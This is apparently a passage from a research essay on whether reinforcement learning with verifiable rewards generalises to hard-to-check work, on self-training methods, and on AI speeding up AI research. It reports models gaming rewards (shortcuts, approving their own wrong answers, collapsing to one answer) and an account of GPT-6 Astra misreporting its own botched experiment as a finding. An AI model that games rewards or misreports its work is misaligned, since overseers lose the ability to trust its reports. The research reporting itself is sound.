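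However, even the legal and medical questions had answer keys, so the study is evidence about transfer between subjects but not about transfer to work that is hard to check.

### Right answers without the right method

A model can also learn to get more answers right without learning a method that would work elsewhere. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two kinds of puzzle, using problems with exactly one best solution.

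In one puzzle, the model has to find the longest sequence of rising numbers in a list, skipping any that don't fit. For 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the answer is 335, 452, 606, with a length of 3. When the reward depended only on getting the length right, after a few updates the model stopped writing out its working and just gave a number. It got the length right more consistently, but was worse than the untrained model at naming the numbers in the sequence.

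Alam and Rastogi could largely predict the trained model's answers from simple features of the list, such as how many numbers it had and how often they rose, but they couldn't predict the untrained model's answers this way at all. This suggests that the trained model was using shortcuts, although the correct answers must also be partly predictable from the same features. The model's failure to name the numbers is stronger evidence of shortcuts.

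In the other puzzle, the model must find the largest set of activities that don't overlap, given their start and end times. Training helped much more on this puzzle. The researchers took 256 answers to each problem and checked the most common one. When training rewarded only the number of activities, the model got that number right on 68% of problems, up from 24%, and the exact list right on 34%, up from almost none. Rewarding the exact list raised accuracy on the list to 72%.

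The usual method starts by sorting the activities by end time. The model often began with a list that looked sorted, but even after training on the exact list, it ordered the activities correctly only 2% of the time. It was evidently finding good schedules in a way that its working didn't show. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded only the sorting, the model gave the sorted list as its final answer and solved almost none of the problems.

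A refund agent that memorised a 14-day limit instead of reading the shop's policy would be taking a similar shortcut.

### New abilities or greater reliability?

Researchers also disagree about whether RLVR teaches models anything new. If it only makes existing skills more reliable, it can't teach a model a skill for refund decisions that the model didn't learn in pretraining.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of maths problems, the share that a 32-billion-parameter model solved within 128 tries was about 9 percentage points higher before training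 than after it.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest school maths problems that the original model solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. They conclude that RLVR helps a model find solutions it could already have found with more tries. Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, did let the model solve problems it could not solve before, even with many tries.

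Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that pass@k makes RLVR look worse than it is. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, then for that problem:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose one of eight training attempts at a problem succeeds, so the chance of success, p, is about 1/8. The chance that 256 attempts all fail is then (7/8)^256, or about one in 700 trillion. More training on this problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's attempts less varied, which can lower pass@256 on other problems. Most of a normal training run goes to problems like this. A fall in average pass@256 could therefore hide some real gains.

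Chen and colleagues found such gains in a 7-billion-parameter model. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that it hadn't solved in 256 tries, although a larger number went from solved to unsolved. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. Much of the usual decline in pass@256 came late in training. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, pass@256 on two maths tests fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, while pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%.

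But a model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it will fail all 256 tries 77% of the time. So the model may have been able to solve some of the newly solvable problems all along.

Evidence from inside the models supports both sides. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that training mostly strengthens reasoning patterns that already dominate in its earliest stages. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 features, or patterns of internal activity linked to reasoning, that were absent at the start of reinforcement learning and clearly present by the end. The scheduling puzzle is another exception to Yue and colleagues' finding. Within 256 tries, Alam and Rastogi's model found the exact list for 64% of problems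 after training, compared with 14% before.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. A long solution is correct only if every step is correct, so small improvements in each step multiply. If a model gets each of 50 steps right 80% of the time, it will complete about one attempt in 70,000. At 95% per step, it will complete about one in 13. A user would see solving the whole problem as a new ability, even though the model hasn't learned any new kind of step.

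This explanation seems the most plausible, and it would allow some transfer to hard-to-check work. An agent that has become more reliable at reading long documents or catching its own mistakes could use those skills on refund cases too, but it wouldn't learn what this shop's customers want.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the hardest problems matter most for extending a model's abilities, but that there is no correct solution to reinforce if every attempt fails. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (November 2026) also found that hard problems did the most to expand what a model could solve, but that long training on them could make it forget easier ones. It describes the debate over whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities as still open.

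### The models in these experiments are small

The main experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, has 671 billion, about 450 times as many as the model in Hu and colleagues' own experiment. The leading companies don't publish the size of their current models.

Hu and colleagues also trained each copy for only 625 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Larger versions of a model did not clearly transfer better, but the largest they tested was small by current standards. These experiments therefore help explain how transfer can fail, but they are much weaker evidence of how far gains carry over in the leading models.

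If a new model does better on tests of legal work, it's hard to say whether practice at maths and code contributed, because developers improve pretraining, RLVR and training with rubrics at the same time.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tests models on tasks its employees regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of staff, and a score of 100% would mean it could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

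Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every one of these submissions if it had come from a person, so the 65% figure doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that needed judgement.

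*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of standard benchmarks. Models with similar scores on standard benchmarks can therefore perform very differently on this kind of work.

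Epoch AI's scores may understate progress, because removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the average down. Epoch AI dropped a task that involved making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

### Legal work and philosophical arguments

Harvey LAB, a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, tests AI agents on realistic legal tasks. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any of the tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 could complete about 16% by November. His two scores come from different pages by the testing company Vals AI, one labelled version 1, so a change in the test may account for part of the rise.

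Arguments in philosophy are even harder to grade because experts often disagree about the conclusion, but they can still judge whether a particular objection is good. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build the LMCA benchmark at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. It has 560 short texts that each defend a position, on subjects such as decision theory and risks from AI, and 1,461 arguments against them.

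Experts rated the arguments using a detailed rubric, and one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of them. The model rates the same arguments. According to Epoch AI, its score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because experts' ratings vary, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score about 85.

In August 2026 the best models were still well below that. Claude Opus 5 led an index that combines LMCA, weighted at 60%, with two other tests, scoring 73.6 out of a realistic maximum of about 91. On one of the other tests, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, Claude Fable 5 answered 98% correctly. So models had nearly mastered the questions with an answer key but still fell well short at judging arguments in related subjects.

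Some of this gap may be easy to close. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports evidence that simple further training can bring out models' ability to judge such arguments. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA scores will start to approach their ceiling around August 2027. Todd expects models to match human experts on LMCA in the first half of 2028.

### Two tests of research taste

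Research taste is the ability to choose promising questions and design informative experiments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested one part of this ability by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers judged them.

The researchers at first agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements one-on-one and kept only the judgements they were confident in, which raised agreement to 68%. Keeping only pairs with a clear difference in score left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

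The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Almost all the others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing, even though those two were among the best models for agent work. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably. But the results suggest that being very good at agent tasks doesn't automatically make a model a good judge of research.

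Todd cites a different benchmark, Tasteval, on which progress sped up around the start of 2026. The model being tested has to design experiments that improve a measurable result, such as a small model's performance on a task after training. A model with better taste reaches the same result with less computing power.

The two benchmarks may differ so much because Tasteval's experiments produce a numerical result, while TASTE's comparisons are decided by opinion. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its developers wrote that it was unclear how well training on one hard-to-check research benchmark would improve performance on others. The developer added that models would probably be much stronger already if such transfer were easy.

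### More output and slightly more results

Even good grades don't show what happens after the work is finished. METR's study found that a code change can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the program's maintainers.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026). At the top of that range, each release involves more than twice as much coding as before.

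There are several possible reasons. Some of the extra code may have little value, or the programmers may be waiting for colleagues to review it and decide what to release. Another possible reason is the one Hong and colleagues give for AI's limited economic effect, that work meeting two-thirds of the standard still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes.

Activity is also much easier to reward than useful releases, so training on activity could go wrong in the same way as the builder's bonus for speed.

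### Will hard-to-check work catch up?

Toby Ord guessed in June 2026 that AI performance on hard-to-check tasks follows a separate curve from performance on checkable ones and will level off lower. Todd, in an essay dated 7 December 2026, argues that performance on hard-to-check tasks is only a couple of years behind and improving quickly. He thinks critics confuse being worse at something with not improving at it.

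Todd gives two reasons to expect continued progress. First, he argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods should still work on harder-to-check tasks, only more slowly. Second, he believes that skills generalise from checkable tasks to the rest, and the small-model experiments give limited support to this. He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but thinks they are probably still improving fast.

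He also points to what people buy. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026. About 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, and they account for about 10% of revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. These figures show demand, but they are a poor measure of quality. If the two percentages cover the same market, these books earn less than half as much on average as other books.

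It helps to separate three questions: how good models are now, how fast they are improving, and where they will stop.

The tests show fairly clearly that models still do worse than experts on Epoch AI's tasks, and at judging arguments and choosing research proposals. Ord and Todd could both accept this result.

They are also improving at several hard-to-check tasks, but it's much harder to compare the speed with progress in maths, because it depends on how the benchmark counts success. Suppose a legal task has 20 independent requirements and counts as complete only if the model meets all of them:

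| Chance of meeting each requirement | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |

A steady rise from 80% to 95% on a benchmark that gave partial credit would appear as a sudden jump on one that counted only complete tasks. For the same reason, a jump from nothing to 16% on Harvey LAB might reflect a modest improvement in the underlying work.

Todd's estimate of a "couple of years" therefore only makes sense for two tasks with comparable scales. It would be more convincing if it were based on pairs of tests that cover the same skill, one with an answer key and one without. Researchers could then measure how long models take to reach the same level on each.

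The data say least about where models will stop. Progress on a benchmark often follows an S-shaped curve, which is slow at first, then fast, then slow again near its maximum. The table shows two invented curves, one that levels off at 100% and one that levels off at 50%:

| Year | Levels off at 100% | Levels off at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 12% | 11% |
| 3 | 27% | 21% |
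| 4 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 73% | 42% |
| 6 | 88% | 47% |

The curves are almost identical for the first two years. A score of 16% falls between years 2 and 3 on both, so we can't tell from it which curve legal work is following.

Ord's guess would gain support if scores stayed nearly flat, well below expert level, over several generations of models that kept improving at maths. There is little sign of that so far. Cooper and colleagues report that scores on their index have risen in roughly a straight line since late 2024. This is evidence against a plateau at the current level, at least for judging arguments, but the scores so far would also fit a plateau slightly higher.

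Human grading also limits what these tests can measure. LMCA scores models on how well they agree with experts, so scores will stop rising at about 85 even if models become better judges than the experts. Anyone looking only at the scores could mistake that limit for a plateau in ability.

### The tasks nobody can put in a benchmark

A benchmark needs a way to grade answers, so even tests of hard-to-check work leave out the cases that are hardest to grade. LMCA covers only whether an objection is good, because the larger question of which position is right has no agreed answer. TASTE keeps the pairs of proposals on which researchers mostly agree and drops the close calls, where taste may matter most. Epoch AI needs criteria that its staff can apply to a finished piece of work.

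All of these tests also give a result soon after the model finishes. A better test of research taste would wait to see which proposals led to important discoveries, but that could take years, and the models in the test would be obsolete by then. The closest thing to a test of delayed outcomes is probably Andon Labs' experiment with 15 real businesses, which stopped after 77 hours.

If models learn more slowly where results are hard to judge, these benchmarks will overstate how fast models are improving across all such work. The bias could be small if the skills that help with gradable tasks help equally with the rest. Checking this would require grades for the missing tasks, such as whether the refund agent's customers were still buying shoes six months later.

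## Can a model improve by setting and grading its own tasks?

If grading the refund agent's replies is too expensive, the shop could let the agent write its own practice requests and grade its own answers. Researchers have tried several versions of this on small models. It works well for coding tasks, where running a program shows which answers are right. Models trained only on their own grades often improve at first too, but in long training runs they tend to become more confident without becoming more accurate.

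### The gap between producing and judging

Self-training can help only where a model judges answers better than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a number called the generation–verification gap. They measured it in four steps:

1. The model answers each question many times (128 in their experiments).
2. The same model grades every answer without seeing the right one.
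3. A program discards the answers with low grades.
4. The gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all the answers.

(Their general definition works for any measure of quality, and the grades can also give answers more or less weight instead of discarding some.)

Suppose the refund agent makes 100 decisions, of which 60 are right. It approves 48 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. Of the 64 approved decisions, 75% are right, so the gap is 15 percentage points, and the agent can improve by imitating the decisions it approved. If it had approved 80% of both the right and the wrong decisions, the gap would be zero and imitating the approved ones would not help.

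The size of the gap depends on the task. On a set of factual questions, the largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, was right 41% of the time but had a gap of less than 1 point. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, the same model was right only 9% of the time, but about 26% of the answers it approved were right. The three smaller Qwen-2 models had gaps close to zero on sudoku, even though checking a finished puzzle is simple. So even when a task is easy to check in principle, the model itself has to be able to check it.

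Repeating the process soon stops helping. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers to school maths problems that the models themselves had approved, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size.

Ordinary RLVR may not widen the gap again. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve problems didn't make it better at checking its own solutions, although training it to check solutions did improve its problem-solving.

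The main designs for self-training differ in how much they leave to the model:

| Design | Who sets the tasks | Who grades the attempts | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | People, without giving answers | The model, by its most common answer | None |
| Self-proposed coding tasks | The model | A program that runs Python code | The result of running the code |
| Self-judging | Usually people | The model | None |
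| Hidden-information game | People supply texts, and a program hides part of each | Copies of the model, by voting | A record of who got the incomplete text |

### Majority voting

The simplest design treats the model's most common answer as the right one. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model answers each question 64 times. Attempts that match the most common answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. GRPO then updates the model as usual.

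Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as whether the shop must grant a refund, and the model votes 15 times. If the votes are independent, the chance that the majority is right depends on the chance that each vote is right:

| Chance that one vote is right | Chance that the majority of 15 is right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 5% |
| 40% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 79% |
| 70% | 95% |

When a model grades its own answers by majority vote, it will usually reward the right answer if it is right 60% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, it will usually reward the wrong answer, and training then strengthens the error. More votes make this worse, because with 101 votes that model's majority vote is right only 2% of the time.

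In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) calculate that a complete update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2, an answer with a probability of 60% rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92% over three complete updates. Real updates are smaller, but as long as the majority answer stays the same, the model eventually gives it every time, whether it's right or wrong.

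The 79% figure is also too optimistic because votes from one model aren't independent: they reflect the same training data and the same misconceptions. Suppose a model always answers 60% of the questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others. All 15 votes then agree on every question, so the majority is right 60% of the time, no better than a single vote. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that a majority can reflect a systematic bias.

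Even so, Zuo and colleagues reported large gains. The table shows accuracy before and after training on AIME 2024, on MATH-500 (500 maths problems) and on the science test GPQA-Diamond:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

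The models trained on the same questions they were tested on, but without the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks it hadn't trained on. After training, its single attempts were more accurate on average than its majority vote had been before.

It's surprising that this worked on AIME, where the 7-billion-parameter model's majority answer was right for only 37% of the questions at the start. Zuo and colleagues say it worked because the model's wrong answers were scattered. Suppose the right answer is 7, and out of ten attempts three say 5, one says 7 and six give other numbers. The vote wrongly picks 5, but the six scattered answers still correctly get a reward of 0. At the start of training, 92% of the rewards on AIME were correct.

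That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the model was right only 12.9% of the time, so a grader that gave every attempt 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time. In the example, GRPO would also reinforce the three attempts that say 5 and penalise the one that says 7. This partial protection is missing when a question has only two possible answers, because all the wrong attempts then give the same answer. This may be one reason for the smaller gains on GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple-choice.

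Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish answers. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems right and 36% of the medium ones, so something other than mathematical ability was probably lowering its score. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71% were right.

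### Self-proposed coding tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model write its own problems as well as solve them. Python, a programming language, provides the answers. Suppose the model writes a program that doubles a number and adds 3, and chooses 5 as the input. Running the program gives 13. There are then three kinds of task:

- **Deduction:** given the program and the input 5, predict the output.
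- **Abduction:** given the program and the output 13, find an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** given a description and some examples of inputs and outputs, write a program that also works on examples the model hasn't seen.

The model gets a reward for solving a task and another for proposing a useful one:

reward for proposing = 1 − share of attempts that succeed

The reward is zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. With eight attempts, a task the model solves once gets a reward of 0.875, and one it solves seven times gets 0.125. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the model can sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty.

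After this training, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on maths benchmarks. Its combined average of 50.4% beat the 48.6% of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. But one of the comparable models scored higher in maths alone, at 45.8%.

The model in *Absolute Zero* gained 15.2 points in maths even though it practised only on code. Six models trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of 0.65 points in maths, but four of them started from a version that already scored 37.0% in maths, so they had less room to improve. The other two started from the same model as *Absolute Zero* and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points.

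Larger models benefited more. The combined average rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and by 13.2 for one with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, from a different family, gained only 3.2 points.

"Zero data" refers only to this stage of training. The model had already learned from a huge amount of human-written code in pretraining. People also chose the three kinds of task and wrote the rewards. They excluded programs whose output can vary between runs, because Python couldn't provide a fixed answer for them.

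### The model as its own judge

When a task has no single right answer, a model can grade its own attempts. *Grad2Reward* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with itself as the judge, and the model did almost as well on HealthBench and three other benchmarks as it did when trained with judges of up to 30 billion parameters.

A model that trains on its own grades can learn to produce answers it approves of without becoming more accurate. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4-billion-parameter model answer school maths problems without writing out its reasoning, judge its own answers and train on those judgements. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Training the same model on the real answers didn't inflate its approval rate, so the self-judging caused the rise.

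Adding more judges helped only a little. Zhou showed the trained model's wrong answers to three judges from different model families, and 55% of those answers were still accepted by all three.

The approval rate can't exceed 100%, so the more accurate a model is, the less it can overrate its own answers. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was about 84% before training, and the gap between its approval rate and its accuracy was only about 9 percentage points afterwards.

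Zhou's remedy is to make the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the one it is given. This cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%, whereas telling it to recompute the answer had not helped. But the remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem and a final answer that a program can compare. A program can't compare replies to a refund request this way, because two good ones may have hardly a sentence in common.

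### Finding the player with missing information

A newer design gives open-ended writing a checkable element. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, call it reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards. Their version, SpyRL, is based on a party game:

1. Five copies of a model get the same document to summarise, but a program hides 20% of the text from one of them, the spy.
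2. All five write a summary.
3. Each player reads all five summaries and votes for the one it thinks the spy wrote.
4. Players get a reward for identifying the spy, which a program checks against its record.
5. In their role as writers, players lose reward for attracting votes.

Suppose the spy gets three votes and one of the four other players gets two. With both of the formula's weights set to 1, the spy's writing reward is −2.5, the suspected player's is −0.875, and the other three get +1.125 each. The rewards add up to zero. Because the spy is handicapped by missing 20% of the document, training compares its rewards with what spies normally get. Without this adjustment, training made the model worse.

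Only the reward for detecting the spy is fully verifiable. The writing reward depends on votes, which reflect the model's own opinion of the writing. The record of who the spy was provides a partial check on that opinion, because players who vote for the wrong reasons will often miss the spy. In 100 games for each kind of writing, GPT-4o, an outside judge, tended to give lower ranks to the summaries and stories that attracted more votes.

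SpyRL's results are good for a method without a separate judge. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, GPT-4o rated the trained model's output above the untrained model's in about 75% of comparisons for summaries and 77% for creative writing. Ten PhD students, who didn't know which model had written each story, preferred those by a trained 4-billion-parameter version to the untrained model's 80% of the time on one set of prompts and 85% on another. SpyRL was about level with a model trained with rubrics and GPT-4o as the judge, at 48% to 49%, and saved about $900 in judging costs.

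The game also works for maths, where the players write a problem based on a text and solve it. The smaller model's average over seven reasoning benchmarks rose from 41.4% to 50.4%. Its MATH-500 score rose from 68.2% to 79.5%, but only to 71.6% when Wang and colleagues removed the spy. Much of the gain therefore depended on the hidden information. The model trained on maths became worse at writing, and GPT-4o preferred its stories to the untrained model's only 41% of the time.

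A shop could hide the delivery date from one copy of its refund agent and reward the other copies for spotting which reply was written without it. This would encourage replies that use all the facts. But it wouldn't show whether a refusal was the right decision, because all the copies could misunderstand the shop's policy in the same way.

### What happens in longer training

Majority voting can work for hundreds of steps and then fail suddenly. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compared it with training on real answers, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On a set of about 17,000 competition problems, the two methods did equally well at first. Accuracy with voting peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer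 to almost every question, which earns the highest possible reward because all the votes agree.

Stopping early avoids the collapse, but developers need some questions with known answers to tell when to stop, so the method still needs a little of the outside checking it was meant to replace.

He and colleagues found that better settings delay the problem without solving it. They tried five rewards based on a model's agreement with itself or its confidence, and adjusted the settings for each. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens, which led to very short answers because each extra token lowers the product. Others led the model to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict.

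To see what the model was learning, they also trained it on 25 maths problems one at a time, with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases it became surer of its original answer, whether or not that answer was right. But training on problems where the rewarded answers were mostly wrong could still help with other problems, and training on small sets of questions didn't cause the collapse. This may be why TTRL, which trains on a few dozen to a few hundred questions, works as well as it does.

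Several methods are meant to make the votes more reliable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) adds a second view of the same data, so that the model can't earn rewards just by answering one version consistently. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check the answers, which can stop a common wrong answer from gaining votes in each round. Adding more votes isn't enough by itself. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that one kind of error in the voted answers generally can't be found or corrected without outside supervision.

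### Random rewards

Some of the reported gains may have little to do with the quality of the rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025.

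This is odd, because random rewards should push every kind of attempt up as often as down. There are three competing explanations:

- **Clipping.** The rule that limits the size of each update can favour attempts that were already likely. For this model, that could mean more of its habit of solving maths problems in the style of computer code.
- **Memorised problems.** Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It had evidently seen many of them before. On newly made problems, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards gave steady gains.
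- **A strong starting model.** Other researchers argue that the effect of clipping is too small to teach anything and report gains in other model families too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that random updates can reinforce useful behaviour that the prompt already brings out.

These explanations could all be partly true. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that on a newer maths test, the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, which suggests that it was learning to present its answers properly.

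The random-reward result weakens the case for majority voting in particular, because many of voting's largest gains come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. We can't isolate the effect of voting by subtracting the random-reward gain of 21.4 points from TTRL's 36.7, because the two experiments used different settings. TTRL's gain of 15 points with Llama-3.1-8B is better evidence that voting itself helps. A convincing test of any self-training method would use several model families, problems written after the models were trained, and a comparison run with random rewards.

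### What the model can't supply

A model can improve without human answers when an external rule still defines success. *Absolute Zero* has the clearest rule, because Python gives the same result however persuasive the model becomes. SpyRL has a rule for who the spy is, but not for what makes a good summary. Majority voting and self-judging have no such rule, so they depend on the model's judgement being right more often than not, and training can gradually make that untrue.

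The refund shop could copy *Absolute Zero* by turning its returns policy into a program. The agent would invent millions of requests, with different products, countries and delivery dates, and the program would work out which refunds were due. With enough practice the agent might apply the policy almost perfectly, but it would not learn whether the policy was good.

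## Can AI improve itself without people setting goals and trade-offs?

To judge its refund policy, the shop needs a training method that works with slow and noisy results, records of how customers reacted, and a view on what counts as better. AI models are already speeding up the search for better training methods, at least where a program can measure the improvement. They may also learn to manage with far fewer records, although nobody has shown this for results that arrive late. But the shop can't work out from records how much revenue to give up for happier customers, unless it wants happy customers only for the revenue they bring.

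### Why AI can work on AI research

A lot of AI research has an automatic measure of success. The most basic is prediction loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. If the model gave the real next token a probability p, the loss on that token is:

loss = −log₂(p)

A language model that gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits on that token, and a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 2 bits. Averaged over millions of tokens, the loss is precise enough to compare two training methods without anyone reading the text. Other parts of AI development have equally simple measures, such as how long a program takes to run. An AI agent can therefore change a training program, run it, check the result and try again.

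In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how much of the company's own research Claude was doing. Three of its tests differ in how clearly someone had defined success:

| Task | How Anthropic measured success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make a small training program run faster | Running time, with checks that the program still works | About 3 times as fast in May 2025, about 52 times in April 2026 |
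| Find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one | Share of a known performance gap closed | AI agents 97%, two human researchers 23% |
| Choose the next step in a research session | The opinion of another copy of Claude | Better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training program four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the 52-fold speed-up is useful for comparing models with each other and with people, but it doesn't mean that real training became 52 times as fast.

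In the supervision project, the agents designed every experiment themselves. They worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, while the two researchers spent about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

The 64% in the last row needs the most caution because Anthropic picked those 129 moments for the researcher's wrong turns. At another 127 moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A researcher in the middle of a session doesn't know which kind of moment it is, so they can't tell when to take the model's advice.

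### How much faster is the research?

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. In the second quarter, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

Faster coding also moves the delay to other work. If writing code takes two-thirds of the time on a project, and reviewing it and deciding what to do next take the rest, then writing code eight times as fast makes the whole project only 2.4 times as fast. Even instant writing would make it only three times as fast. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that eight times as much code implies that researchers' output more than doubled, if the new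 code is as good as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

Asking the researchers isn't very reliable either. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude as without it. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

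Experiments have also become harder to run. METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers by having them do some tasks without it, but more and more developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the results would understate the benefit. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

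METR then looked at the models instead of the people. From August to October 2026, a small team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an index of scores on checkable tasks, which covers unreleased models too. EconoTimes, in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, report these estimates:

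| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
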